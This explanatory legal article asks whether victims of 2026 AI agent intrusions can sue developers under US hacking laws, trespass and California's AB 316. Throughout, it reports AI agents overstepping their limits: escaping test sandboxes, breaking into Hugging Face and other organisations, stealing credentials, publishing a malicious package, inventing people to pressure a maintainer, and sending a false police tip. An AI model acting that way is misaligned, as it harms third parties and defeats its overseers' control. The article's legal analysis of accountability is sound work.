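# Can victims of AI intrusions sue the developers? Private claims, settlements and accountability

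## What happened in the AI intrusions of 2026, and what does it mean to sue over one?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking many actions itself, such as running code or using websites. In 2026, agents from three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, entered the computer systems of outside organisations without permission. This happened mostly during tests of how well the models could hack, and no one at the companies had picked those organisations as targets. These were AI intrusions, meaning unauthorised access to someone's computer system in which an AI agent does all or most of the work.

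The organisations that were broken into had to spend time and money on repairs, and some lost control of private data. They might recover some of their losses from the developer, the company that built the model, through a private claim. In a private claim, the harmed party, rather than the state, seeks compensation or a court order. The companies known to have suffered break-ins have not sued, and the existing suits come from other people. US law, particularly Californian law, matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco and the first suits are in California.

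### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people store and share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the production infrastructure that runs its live service. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion itself, partly with its own AI tools. It did not yet know whose model the attacker was using.

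OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. It had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents broke into Hugging Face in search of the test's solutions. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 separate actions, which ran from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. These details come from Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

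OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's live systems on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The agents ran their own commands on 41 production machines, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected passwords and keys to the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging system. Customers were less affected. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and some records of search queries. It found no tampering with the public models and software that its users download.

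Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. It did not say how much this cost. The harm consisted largely of staff time, fees and copied data, and there was no physical damage or injury.

Other organisations suffered smaller intrusions along the way. OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four outside services that its agents had entered with credentials left exposed on the internet. The agents relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read the remaining two. They also took over a program run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the main attack. They wanted nothing from the customer except the use of a computer. They did not compromise Modal's own platform.

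OpenAI was slow to connect the attack with itself. On 17 July it wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led its security staff to unusual activity in its own research systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI made this public the next day. Hugging Face therefore could not have named a defendant for a week after the attack ended.

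A victim's lawyer would begin with the dates of the earlier warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents reach the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal OpenAI server. The company took the server offline, applied fixes and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

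### Anthropic, Meta and the outside testers

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records. It started on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases, among 141,006 test runs, in which its model, Claude, had broken into a real organisation. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to contact the third.

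Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for developers, supplied the test environments for all three. In its instructions, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In the most damaging case, Claude confused a fictional target with a real company of nearly the same name. Over four runs, it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library most Python programmers install code from. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to get into a live database. In the remaining case, Claude scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one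 company's application, but stopped after recognising that the company was real.

In September Anthropic published a longer analysis that disclosed further harm. During the attack on the similarly named company, Claude had downloaded every user's email address, read private chats and deleted a user's account. Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that it had missed in its first search. An early version of another Claude model had gained administrator access to a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information. Nobody at Anthropic knew about this for about seven months. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. In July it had attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, but it now partly blamed reckless behaviour by the models. It has not named the victims.

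Meta's case also involved Irregular. On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, after an error by Meta's testing partner left the model with internet access (Reuters, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, 2026). A source quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the victim's internal systems. Meta did not name the company. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta questioning whether its safeguards and monitoring had been adequate.

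The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident after deliberately giving agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, so a claimant would have little to claim for.

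### The disclosures of September and October

The further cases that came out in the autumn were more mixed. OpenAI disclosed six on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 25 September it had notified dozens of third parties (*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens*, 2026). Some had had their access controls bypassed, while others only had to clean up "agent spam", OpenAI's term for material that agents had posted on their sites. More than 50 images from ChatGPT users had also appeared online (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*).

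OpenAI later said that its agents had also used two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, and data from the Census Bureau. The company found that they had read only public information. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, separately reported that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack an Education Department website. Huamani and Burke (2026) describe both accounts in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*.

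On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases in which Claude had run commands on a server through a software flaw, worked around restrictions on data, or submitted forms it should have left alone. Some involved federal, state and local government sites. Anthropic rated the real-world effect as minimal in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which a Claude model sent a police department a made-up tip about a homicide. A week later OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" and had taken months to find or disclose them, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

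Not all of the disclosed "incidents" are intrusions, so counting them is a poor guide to the number of possible lawsuits. An agent reading a public page in breach of the site's terms is very different from one taking over a server, and a false police tip can be made without a break-in.

### Three kinds of case

In nearly all these incidents, the agent belonged to the developer and was running in testing or internal use. The developer was therefore also the deployer, the party that puts an agent to work, with no customer between it and the victim. But Irregular, an outside tester, might be a second defendant alongside Anthropic or Meta, and in the British case the deployer was another outside tester, AISI, which had borrowed other companies' models.

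The situation is different when a customer gives an agent a lawful job and the agent breaks into a system while doing it. Suppose a travel firm, the deployer, tells an agent to collect hotel prices, and the agent guesses a password and copies a rival's booking database. The rival could blame the travel firm for how it used the agent, the developer for how it built the model, or both.

A criminal may also use a model to break in. In that case someone intended the harm, but that person may be anonymous, abroad or penniless, so the victim may turn to the developer as the only party able to pay.

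AISI similarly distinguishes people who deliberately misuse public models from capable agents that exceed their authority inside a laboratory. The victim may not be able to tell which it is facing. As far as Hugging Face could tell, it was dealing with a criminal, and in its announcement of 16 July it wondered whether the attacker had defeated the safeguards of a commercial model or was running a freely downloadable one.

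### How a US civil claim runs

A civil claim usually starts outside court, with a demand. The harmed party writes to the company it holds responsible, explains what happened and asks for a remedy, such as money, a promise or access to records. Many disputes end at this point. Hugging Face has made demands of OpenAI but has not sued.

If the demand fails, the claimant can file a complaint, which opens the lawsuit and sets out the facts, the laws the defendant allegedly broke and the remedy the plaintiff wants. US courts often accept a complaint against an unknown "Doe" defendant and let the plaintiff use subpoenas to find a name, so Hugging Face could have filed even before 20 July. This does not help a company that has not noticed the break-in. The plaintiff also needs standing, meaning an injury of the kind the law recognises. A firm that paid to rebuild its servers should have little trouble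 showing one. Someone whose email address an agent copied, but who suffered no further harm, may well have trouble doing so.

The defendant usually responds first with a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes for now that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would give any remedy. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove anything yet, but the allegations must be specific enough to make the claim plausible. This stage matters a great deal for AI intrusions because some of the main open questions are questions of law, which a judge can answer without hearing evidence. One is whether a hacking statute applies to a company whose AI agent attacked a target the company never chose. Plaintiffs could also make unusually specific allegations, because OpenAI itself has published the dates, the number of machines and the warnings its staff received.

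A claim that survives goes on to discovery, in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testify under oath. The plaintiff would want the execution traces, which record what the agent did and, if the developer kept it, the agent's written reasoning. It would also want employees' messages about the early alerts. Discovery is expensive for both sides, and a defendant that doesn't want outsiders reading its files has good reason to settle before it starts.

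Most civil cases end in settlement, a contract that closes the dispute, usually for payment, without a ruling on who was right. If a case doesn't settle, the judge may decide it without a trial if no important fact is in dispute. Otherwise it goes to trial, where the plaintiff must generally show that its version is more likely true than not. If the plaintiff wins, the court can award damages (money for the harm done) or issue an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it).

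The government brings a prosecution to punish a crime, and it must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A victim can report a crime, as Hugging Face did, but cannot make a prosecutor act on it. In August, Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the main federal hacking law. He compared the incident with the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread far beyond the control of the graduate student who released it in 1988 and was later convicted. Courts sometimes order a convicted defendant to repay the victim, but only if a prosecutor has chosen to bring charges.

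Regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general also act for the public. They can demand documents, seek penalties and obtain orders that change how a company works, but the hacked company may get nothing. A senator's letter has even less force, since Meta could answer every question in it without paying anyone.

Of these outcomes, only a court's ruling makes precedent, a decision that later courts must follow or at least consider. Later judges need to know why an earlier judge applied the law to the facts in a particular way, and neither a settlement nor a jury's bare verdict explains this. A published decision of the California Court of Appeal binds the state's trial courts, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, binds the federal trial courts below it. A trial judge's order on a motion to dismiss binds nobody outside the case,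 but other judges can cite it, and a well-reasoned order may influence them strongly when hardly any other decisions exist.

English courts follow precedent too, but the exchange of documents is narrower than in American discovery, and the loser normally pays much of the winner's legal costs. In most of continental Europe, a claimant has even fewer ways to make a company hand over documents.

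## Do computer-hacking laws let a victim sue the developer?

The two main hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), are criminal statutes that also let victims sue. On the known facts, Hugging Face could satisfy almost every condition of both. State of mind would be hard to prove, because OpenAI did not choose Hugging Face as a target and had meant to keep its agents inside a closed test. A third claim, trespass to chattels, is a judge-made rule against interfering with movable property, including computers. It raises the same problem and also requires harm to the machines themselves.

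### What the federal law requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, prohibits seven categories of conduct, according to *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2020). Under subsection (g), anyone who suffers "damage or loss" because of a violation may sue the violator for compensation and an injunction. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant committed one of the offences, but only to the lower civil standard of proof, and no prosecutor needs to have charged anyone.

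Most CFAA offences involve access "without authorization" to a "protected computer", which in practice means almost any machine connected to the internet. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. The gate was down at Hugging Face, because the agents exploited flaws to run their own code on its production machines and nobody with authority had let them in. A plaintiff would have a much weaker claim if an agent had only read public pages on a government website, because the Ninth Circuit indicated in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) that the CFAA probably does not cover data open to the general public.

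The plaintiff's case must also fall into one of five categories. Four concern medical care, physical injury, threats to public health or safety, and certain government computers. Businesses nearly always use the remaining one, a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. "Loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring systems, and revenue lost while a service was down. Hugging Face had 41 affected machines and outside forensic specialists to pay, so it almost certainly spent more than $5,000. Staff time counts too. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit accepted the hours that Facebook's employees spent investigating and responding.

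Some smaller victims might not have $5,000 in losses. The agents only read two of the four accounts they entered on other services, and the owners may have done little more than change a password. Those owners couldn't add their costs to Hugging Face's, because only the federal government may combine losses from related intrusions into different computers. Prosecutors can also rely on damage to ten or more computers in a year, but Congress did not make that a ground for civil suits.

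A victim has two years to sue from the act or from the discovery of the damage. Hugging Face detected the intrusion in mid-July 2026, so it has until about mid-July 2028. Counting from discovery matters more to the third party whose machine a Claude model entered in January 2026, because Anthropic itself did not learn of that intrusion for about seven months.

Subsection (g) ends by barring suits for "negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware" (*§ 7.06 Civil Liability Under the CFAA*). This prevents people from bringing ordinary complaints about faulty products under the CFAA. Congress added the bar in 2001, two years after federal judge Heartfield in Texas let laptop buyers continue a CFAA suit against Toshiba and a component maker, NEC, over an alleged hardware defect (*Order Denying Motions for Partial Summary Judgment*).

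OpenAI would probably invoke this bar, arguing that Hugging Face is really complaining about a badly built model and an insecure test environment. Hugging Face could reply that it objects to what OpenAI did with the software. OpenAI has described the model that mainly drove the attack as an internal prototype it never intended to release, so this was not a product that failed while a customer was using it. Hugging Face probably has the better argument if it focuses its complaint on the decisions to start and continue the tests. If it relies on the flaw that let the agents escape the test environment, the bar becomes a serious obstacle.

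### *Amazon v. Perplexity*: who accesses a computer when an agent does?

The closest litigated case involves shopping on Amazon with Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which a user might ask to find a product. The Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026). The browser runs on the user's computer, and the Assistant works in the user's own Amazon account.

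Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and CDAFA.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She relied on *Power Ventures*, in which a company had kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' permission after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" of a violation and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the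 appeal.

At the hearing in June, the appeal judges were unsure which analogy fit the case. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," Judge Eric Tung said, as Stockopedia reported. He suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The CFAA's offences apply to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers either, because the user's browser communicated with them. The user had therefore accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

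The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried about exposing ordinary users of agents to criminal liability, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). This caution also applies to civil suits, because the same words define both the crime and the private claim.

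Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' control over potentially destructive agents. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The August ruling addressed only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far, so it does not finally decide even this dispute.

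Hugging Face's position is different because no outside user was involved in the break-in. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Comet enters an account only after an Amazon customer has logged in and given it the task. Nobody with a right to enter Hugging Face's private systems sent OpenAI's agents there. OpenAI's staff started them on the company's own research systems, so if an agent is a tool, OpenAI looks like the one using it.

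The Ninth Circuit left room for this conclusion because, as ZwillGen notes, it declined to decide whether a developer with more control over its agent could itself be accessing a site. But OpenAI could use the same reasoning to argue that no person accessed Hugging Face's computers, since nobody told the agents to go there, whereas Perplexity's users told the Assistant to go to Amazon. A judge may well be reluctant to accept that argument, especially when one company built the agents, set their task and ran them. Even if the judge rejected it, Hugging Face would still have to show that the access was intentional.

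### Did OpenAI intend the access?

Calling the agent a tool helps Hugging Face's argument on access but weakens its argument on intent, because a tool has no state of mind for a court to attribute to its owner. Courts normally attribute to a company what its employees intend or know, so Hugging Face would need evidence of what people at OpenAI intended or knew. Four of the CFAA's offences come closest to the facts.

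| Offence in section 1030 | Required state of mind | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation | The defendant obtains information |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causing the transmission of code or commands, and intending damage | Damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorisation, and recklessness about damage | Damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation | Damage and loss |

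The offence in (a)(2)(C) is the easiest for Hugging Face to prove, because the agents clearly obtained information, including four private code repositories. The other offences require "damage", meaning impairment of data or systems. Hugging Face could probably show damage, since it had to rebuild machines, but it would have to argue the point.

OpenAI can argue that it did not intend to enter a stranger's computer. It wanted the agents to attack practice targets in an isolated environment, but they found a vulnerability in the proxy that was the environment's only link to the outside. The history of the CFAA supports this argument. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the basic access offence, and the Senate committee said it wanted to exclude mistaken, inadvertent and careless access.

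Perplexity made a related argument in its appeal, denying that building Comet and responding automatically to users' prompts amounted to intentional access, according to MLex's *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit* (2026). The court did not need to decide this. The argument would be weaker for OpenAI, which both built and ran its agents.

The case for liability begins with OpenAI's decision to give highly capable models a hacking task and switch off their usual safeguards. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), by lawyers at Ballard Spahr, argues that this makes a plausible theory of recklessness under (a)(5)(B). However, the recklessness in that offence relates to the damage, and the defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally. An older manual by the Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section lists the offence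 as "Intentional Access and Reckless Damage".

The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite do not resolve this problem, because both defendants meant their software to reach other people's machines, and OpenAI had no such plan for its agents. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a judge let a car owner's CFAA claim proceed after a software update that Porsche sent remotely to the car allegedly caused damage. The other case involved Robert Morris, who released the worm of 1988. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the access, but did not have to prove he intended the damage.

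Hugging Face could have a stronger argument that OpenAI knew what would happen, or was wilfully blind to it. Courts often treat a result as intended if the person acting knew that it was practically certain. They can also treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it.

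The evidence would be the warnings that OpenAI received before it resumed hacking tests on 7 July, two days before the agents' first recovered actions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. On 20 July OpenAI also disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped a sandbox, a closed test environment, and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Hugging Face's lawyers would want to know when that happened and who at OpenAI knew about it before the July tests.

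On the public record, OpenAI still has the stronger case under the CFAA. Its staff had been warned that agents could get out and would seize machines inside the company, but not that an attack on an outside company was practically certain. OpenAI also applied fixes before it resumed testing, which looks more like an inadequate response than a deliberate effort not to know. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech*, wilful blindness requires more than recklessness or negligence. An internal message predicting that the agents would break into outside systems could change this assessment, as could evidence that someone watched the attack and let it continue.

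Hugging Face would need discovery to find such a message, and it would first have to survive a motion to dismiss. Federal rules let a plaintiff allege intent and knowledge in general terms. A judge could find that the published warnings make the allegation plausible, even if they would not be enough to win at trial.

Intent would be even harder to prove in a claim against Anthropic, which had told Claude that there was no internet connection and apparently believed it. In one run Claude recognised that its target was a real company, but this does not show what Anthropic's staff intended. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, says of all these incidents that an agent's understanding may be relevant to whether the company supervised it adequately, but does not by itself settle legal intent.

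Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime if the person intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised, but unlike the CFAA, it gives victims no right to sue. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems also requires member states to punish intentional intrusions, and leaves victims' compensation largely to national law.

### California's hacking law

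CDAFA, section 502 of California's Penal Code, is easier on plaintiffs. The owner or lessee of a computer, program or data can sue over any loss from a violation, with no $5,000 minimum, and has three years to do so. It can recover what it reasonably spent on checking whether an intruder had altered anything, and the court may award lawyers' fees. CDAFA does not expressly bar claims over negligent design. The Modal customer whose program the agents took over could probably sue too, even if it only rented the computing power.

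The wording on access is also broader, because one offence covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. OpenAI started the agents, so it caused the access in the ordinary sense, even if a court decided that it had not entered Hugging Face's systems itself. Another provision treats a person who causes access to a computer in one jurisdiction from another as having personally accessed it in both, which helps a victim whose machines are outside California.

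*Amazon v. Perplexity* is less of an obstacle here than it might seem. The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's CDAFA claim for the same reason as its CFAA claim, but it framed the question around "the person accessing or causing the access", as quoted by McCarthy. Perplexity's users had caused the access to Amazon, whereas OpenAI is the only candidate for having caused the access to Hugging Face. California courts are also free to disagree with a federal court about what a California statute means.

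The remaining requirement, "knowingly", is easier to prove than the CFAA's "intentionally", and wilful blindness fits it more naturally. Hugging Face would have to show only that OpenAI knew its agents were entering outside systems or would do so, not that it wanted anyone to enter them. Even this is difficult on the published facts, since OpenAI apparently did not connect the attack with its own agents until days after it ended. Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code bars a developer from arguing in its defence that the AI acted autonomously, but the plaintiff must still prove knowledge where the offence requires it.

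CDAFA is still the more promising of the two statutes for Hugging Face. A judge could accept that restarting the tests after the warnings amounted to knowledge without having to find that OpenAI intended a break-in. The advocacy group LASST, which is not one of the hacked companies, also relies on CDAFA in its own suit.

### Trespass to chattels

Trespass to chattels, a legal claim much older than computers, lets the owner of movable property sue someone who intentionally interferes with it and causes harm. In California the leading case on computers is *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six rounds of critical emails to as many as 35,000 of the company's staff over about two years. Intel tried to block them and then sued. The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for Hamidi because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked.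 The time staff lost reading and discussing the emails did not count as harm to the computers.

Hugging Face has a much better claim of harm than Intel had, because Hugging Face had to rebuild the machines the agents compromised. The Modal customer could argue that the agents took over computing capacity it was paying for. A victim whose data the agents only read would probably lose under *Hamidi*, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

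Clean-up costs are a weaker basis for a trespass to chattels claim than for one under the hacking statutes. In *Hamidi*, the court thought it circular for Intel to count its effort to block the emails as the harm that made them wrongful. Hugging Face would do better to rely more on the cost of repairing machines that the agents altered than on the cost of its investigation or new precautions.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, thinks operators need legal backing against hostile attacks but also tend to claim more control over access than they should have. The harm requirement in *Hamidi* partly addresses that problem, and the attack on Hugging Face is very different from the unwelcome but harmless visits he worries about.

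Intent remains a problem, because Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI interfered deliberately or knew that interference was substantially certain. It would again have to rely on the warnings of May to July. But trespass to chattels is a purely civil claim, so OpenAI could not ask the court to resolve doubts in its favour under the rule of lenity. The Ninth Circuit also expressly left tort claims open in *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

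## Can a developer answer that the AI acted on its own?

In California, a developer cannot defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Since 1 January 2026, state law has barred this defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. The ban changes little for developers, because the defence was already weak and a victim must still prove every part of an existing legal claim. It would help victims more if courts treated an agent like an employee, whose employer pays for harm done at work, or if legislatures made developers liable for AI conduct that would be unlawful if a human did it. Bills in New York and Rhode Island propose the second approach.

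### Why a developer would want to argue this

The law attributes acts to persons, meaning human beings and organisations such as companies, and a company acts through its staff. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone at the company deciding that they should, and an agent is not a person. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law article, points out that current law treats an AI like any other property, so a victim cannot sue it. A developer could try to use this gap by arguing that the AI, not the company, acted against the victim, and that an AI cannot be liable.

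In a negligence case, lawyers would probably frame this defense as an argument about causation. A careless defendant can escape liability if an independent and unforeseeable event came between its carelessness and the harm. The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, warned that defendants might describe an AI's decision as such an event.

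Developers would find it difficult to argue after the 2026 intrusions that the AI acted on its own. A model that a company trained, instructed and ran is not independent of that company the way a storm or a stranger is. Courts also rarely excuse a defendant because of a later event that it should have guarded against, and the obvious danger of testing hacking agents is that they will escape the test and break into someone else's systems.

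The defence that an AI acted on its own had not been tested in California when legislators considered banning it. Their main example was a case against Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

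### What California's AB 316 changes

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, so it was in force when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

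The law covers a wide range of defendants. OpenAI both developed and used its agents. A customer who puts an agent to work is also a user, and an outside tester such as Irregular probably is too. The law sets no minimum model size and applies even if the developer hasn't released the model, so it covers internal research prototypes.

AB 316 removes a defence but does not give victims a new claim. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of an existing one, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). OpenAI can therefore still deny that it had the intent or knowledge that the hacking laws require, because these are elements of the plaintiff's case. AB 316 is also a state law, so it cannot change the defences to a federal CFAA claim.

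The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI had behaved. The legislature responded on 2 September 2025 by adding subdivision (c), which preserves "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity". The Children's Advocacy Institute (2025), which co-sponsored the bill, told the governor that the Senate's amendments had removed the opposition.

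OpenAI can argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the route the agents took out of the test environment, but it cannot argue that it escapes liability because the agents chose to attack Hugging Face. Judges would find these arguments hard to separate, since the same log, showing an agent discovering an unknown flaw, would support both. A judge might have to tell the jury what it may use the log for.

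AB 316's wording is also loose, because a defendant has to prove an affirmative defence, whereas the plaintiff normally has to prove causation. A court is unlikely to conclude that the bill shifted that burden, because the Senate committee said it left plaintiffs' obligations unchanged.

The law's reference to other people's fault could reduce what a victim recovers. California divides responsibility by percentage, so OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face was partly at fault because of the security holes it later closed, and Anthropic could argue that Irregular was partly at fault. A developer cannot assign a share of the blame to the AI, because that would amount to arguing that the AI acted on its own, which the law bans.

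Anthropic's case shows that developers have lost little of their ability to defend themselves. In a California court, Anthropic could not defend itself by arguing that its models had behaved recklessly, but it could still present evidence that the behaviour was unexpected. The plaintiff could respond that Anthropic had trained the models and was testing them to find out what they would do.

TechNet also objected that the bill risked making companies liable for any harm associated with AI, however careful they had been. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), replied that the bill left the grounds for liability unchanged and removed a theoretical defence that was unlikely to succeed. The law firm Baker Botts similarly thinks that AB 316 spells out what courts would probably have decided. In practice, the law saves victims from having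 to pay lawyers to fight the point, perhaps through an appeal.

### Could a court treat the agent like an employee?

An employer must pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes within the scope of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If courts applied this rule to AI agents, Hugging Face would have to show that the break-in was within the scope of the agents' work, but not that anyone at OpenAI was careless.

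OpenAI would reply that it had confined the agents to a closed environment, so attacking another company was outside their job. With human employees, this would not be enough, because otherwise any employer could avoid liability by prohibiting misconduct in its rules. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus*, an English case of 1862, a bus driver obstructed a rival's bus although his employer had forbidden it in writing. The employer was still liable because the driver was trying to do the company's business.

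American law similarly looks at purpose. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law. Under the Restatement, an employee leaves the scope of the job by following an independent course of conduct that serves no purpose of the employer. The paper also cites a 1995 California case in which a hospital was not liable for an employee's sexual assault on a patient.

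OpenAI's agents had no such private purpose, since they were trying to get the solutions to the test OpenAI had set them. The idea of scope therefore works well for an agent that pursues its assigned goal by forbidden means, and the break-in would probably fall within scope.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) offers the most detailed test. A court would use the agent's log to check whether a person had set a goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harmful act, whether the agent's permissions covered the act, and whether the agent took a high-risk step without asking. An unauthorised step towards the assigned goal still counts as part of the task. Only an agent that has substituted a new goal is on a "frolic", the legal term for a departure so complete that an employer would no longer be liable.

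In Yao's view, the person who set the task is not always liable. In one example, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor, because he chose the result and left the method to the agent. Responsibility would then tend to shift to the company that built or deployed the agent without suitable limits. If the agent had been on a frolic, Yao would hold the developer liable for a defective product. OpenAI was the user, deployer and developer, so it would be responsible on either view.

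A narrower test would suit OpenAI better. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), discussing Indian law, suggests that a court would ask whether an act was within the agent's "configured scope". If that scope means the limits the developer wrote down, OpenAI could argue that any escape was outside it by definition. This argument would repeat the rulebook problem, and a court should be wary of it.

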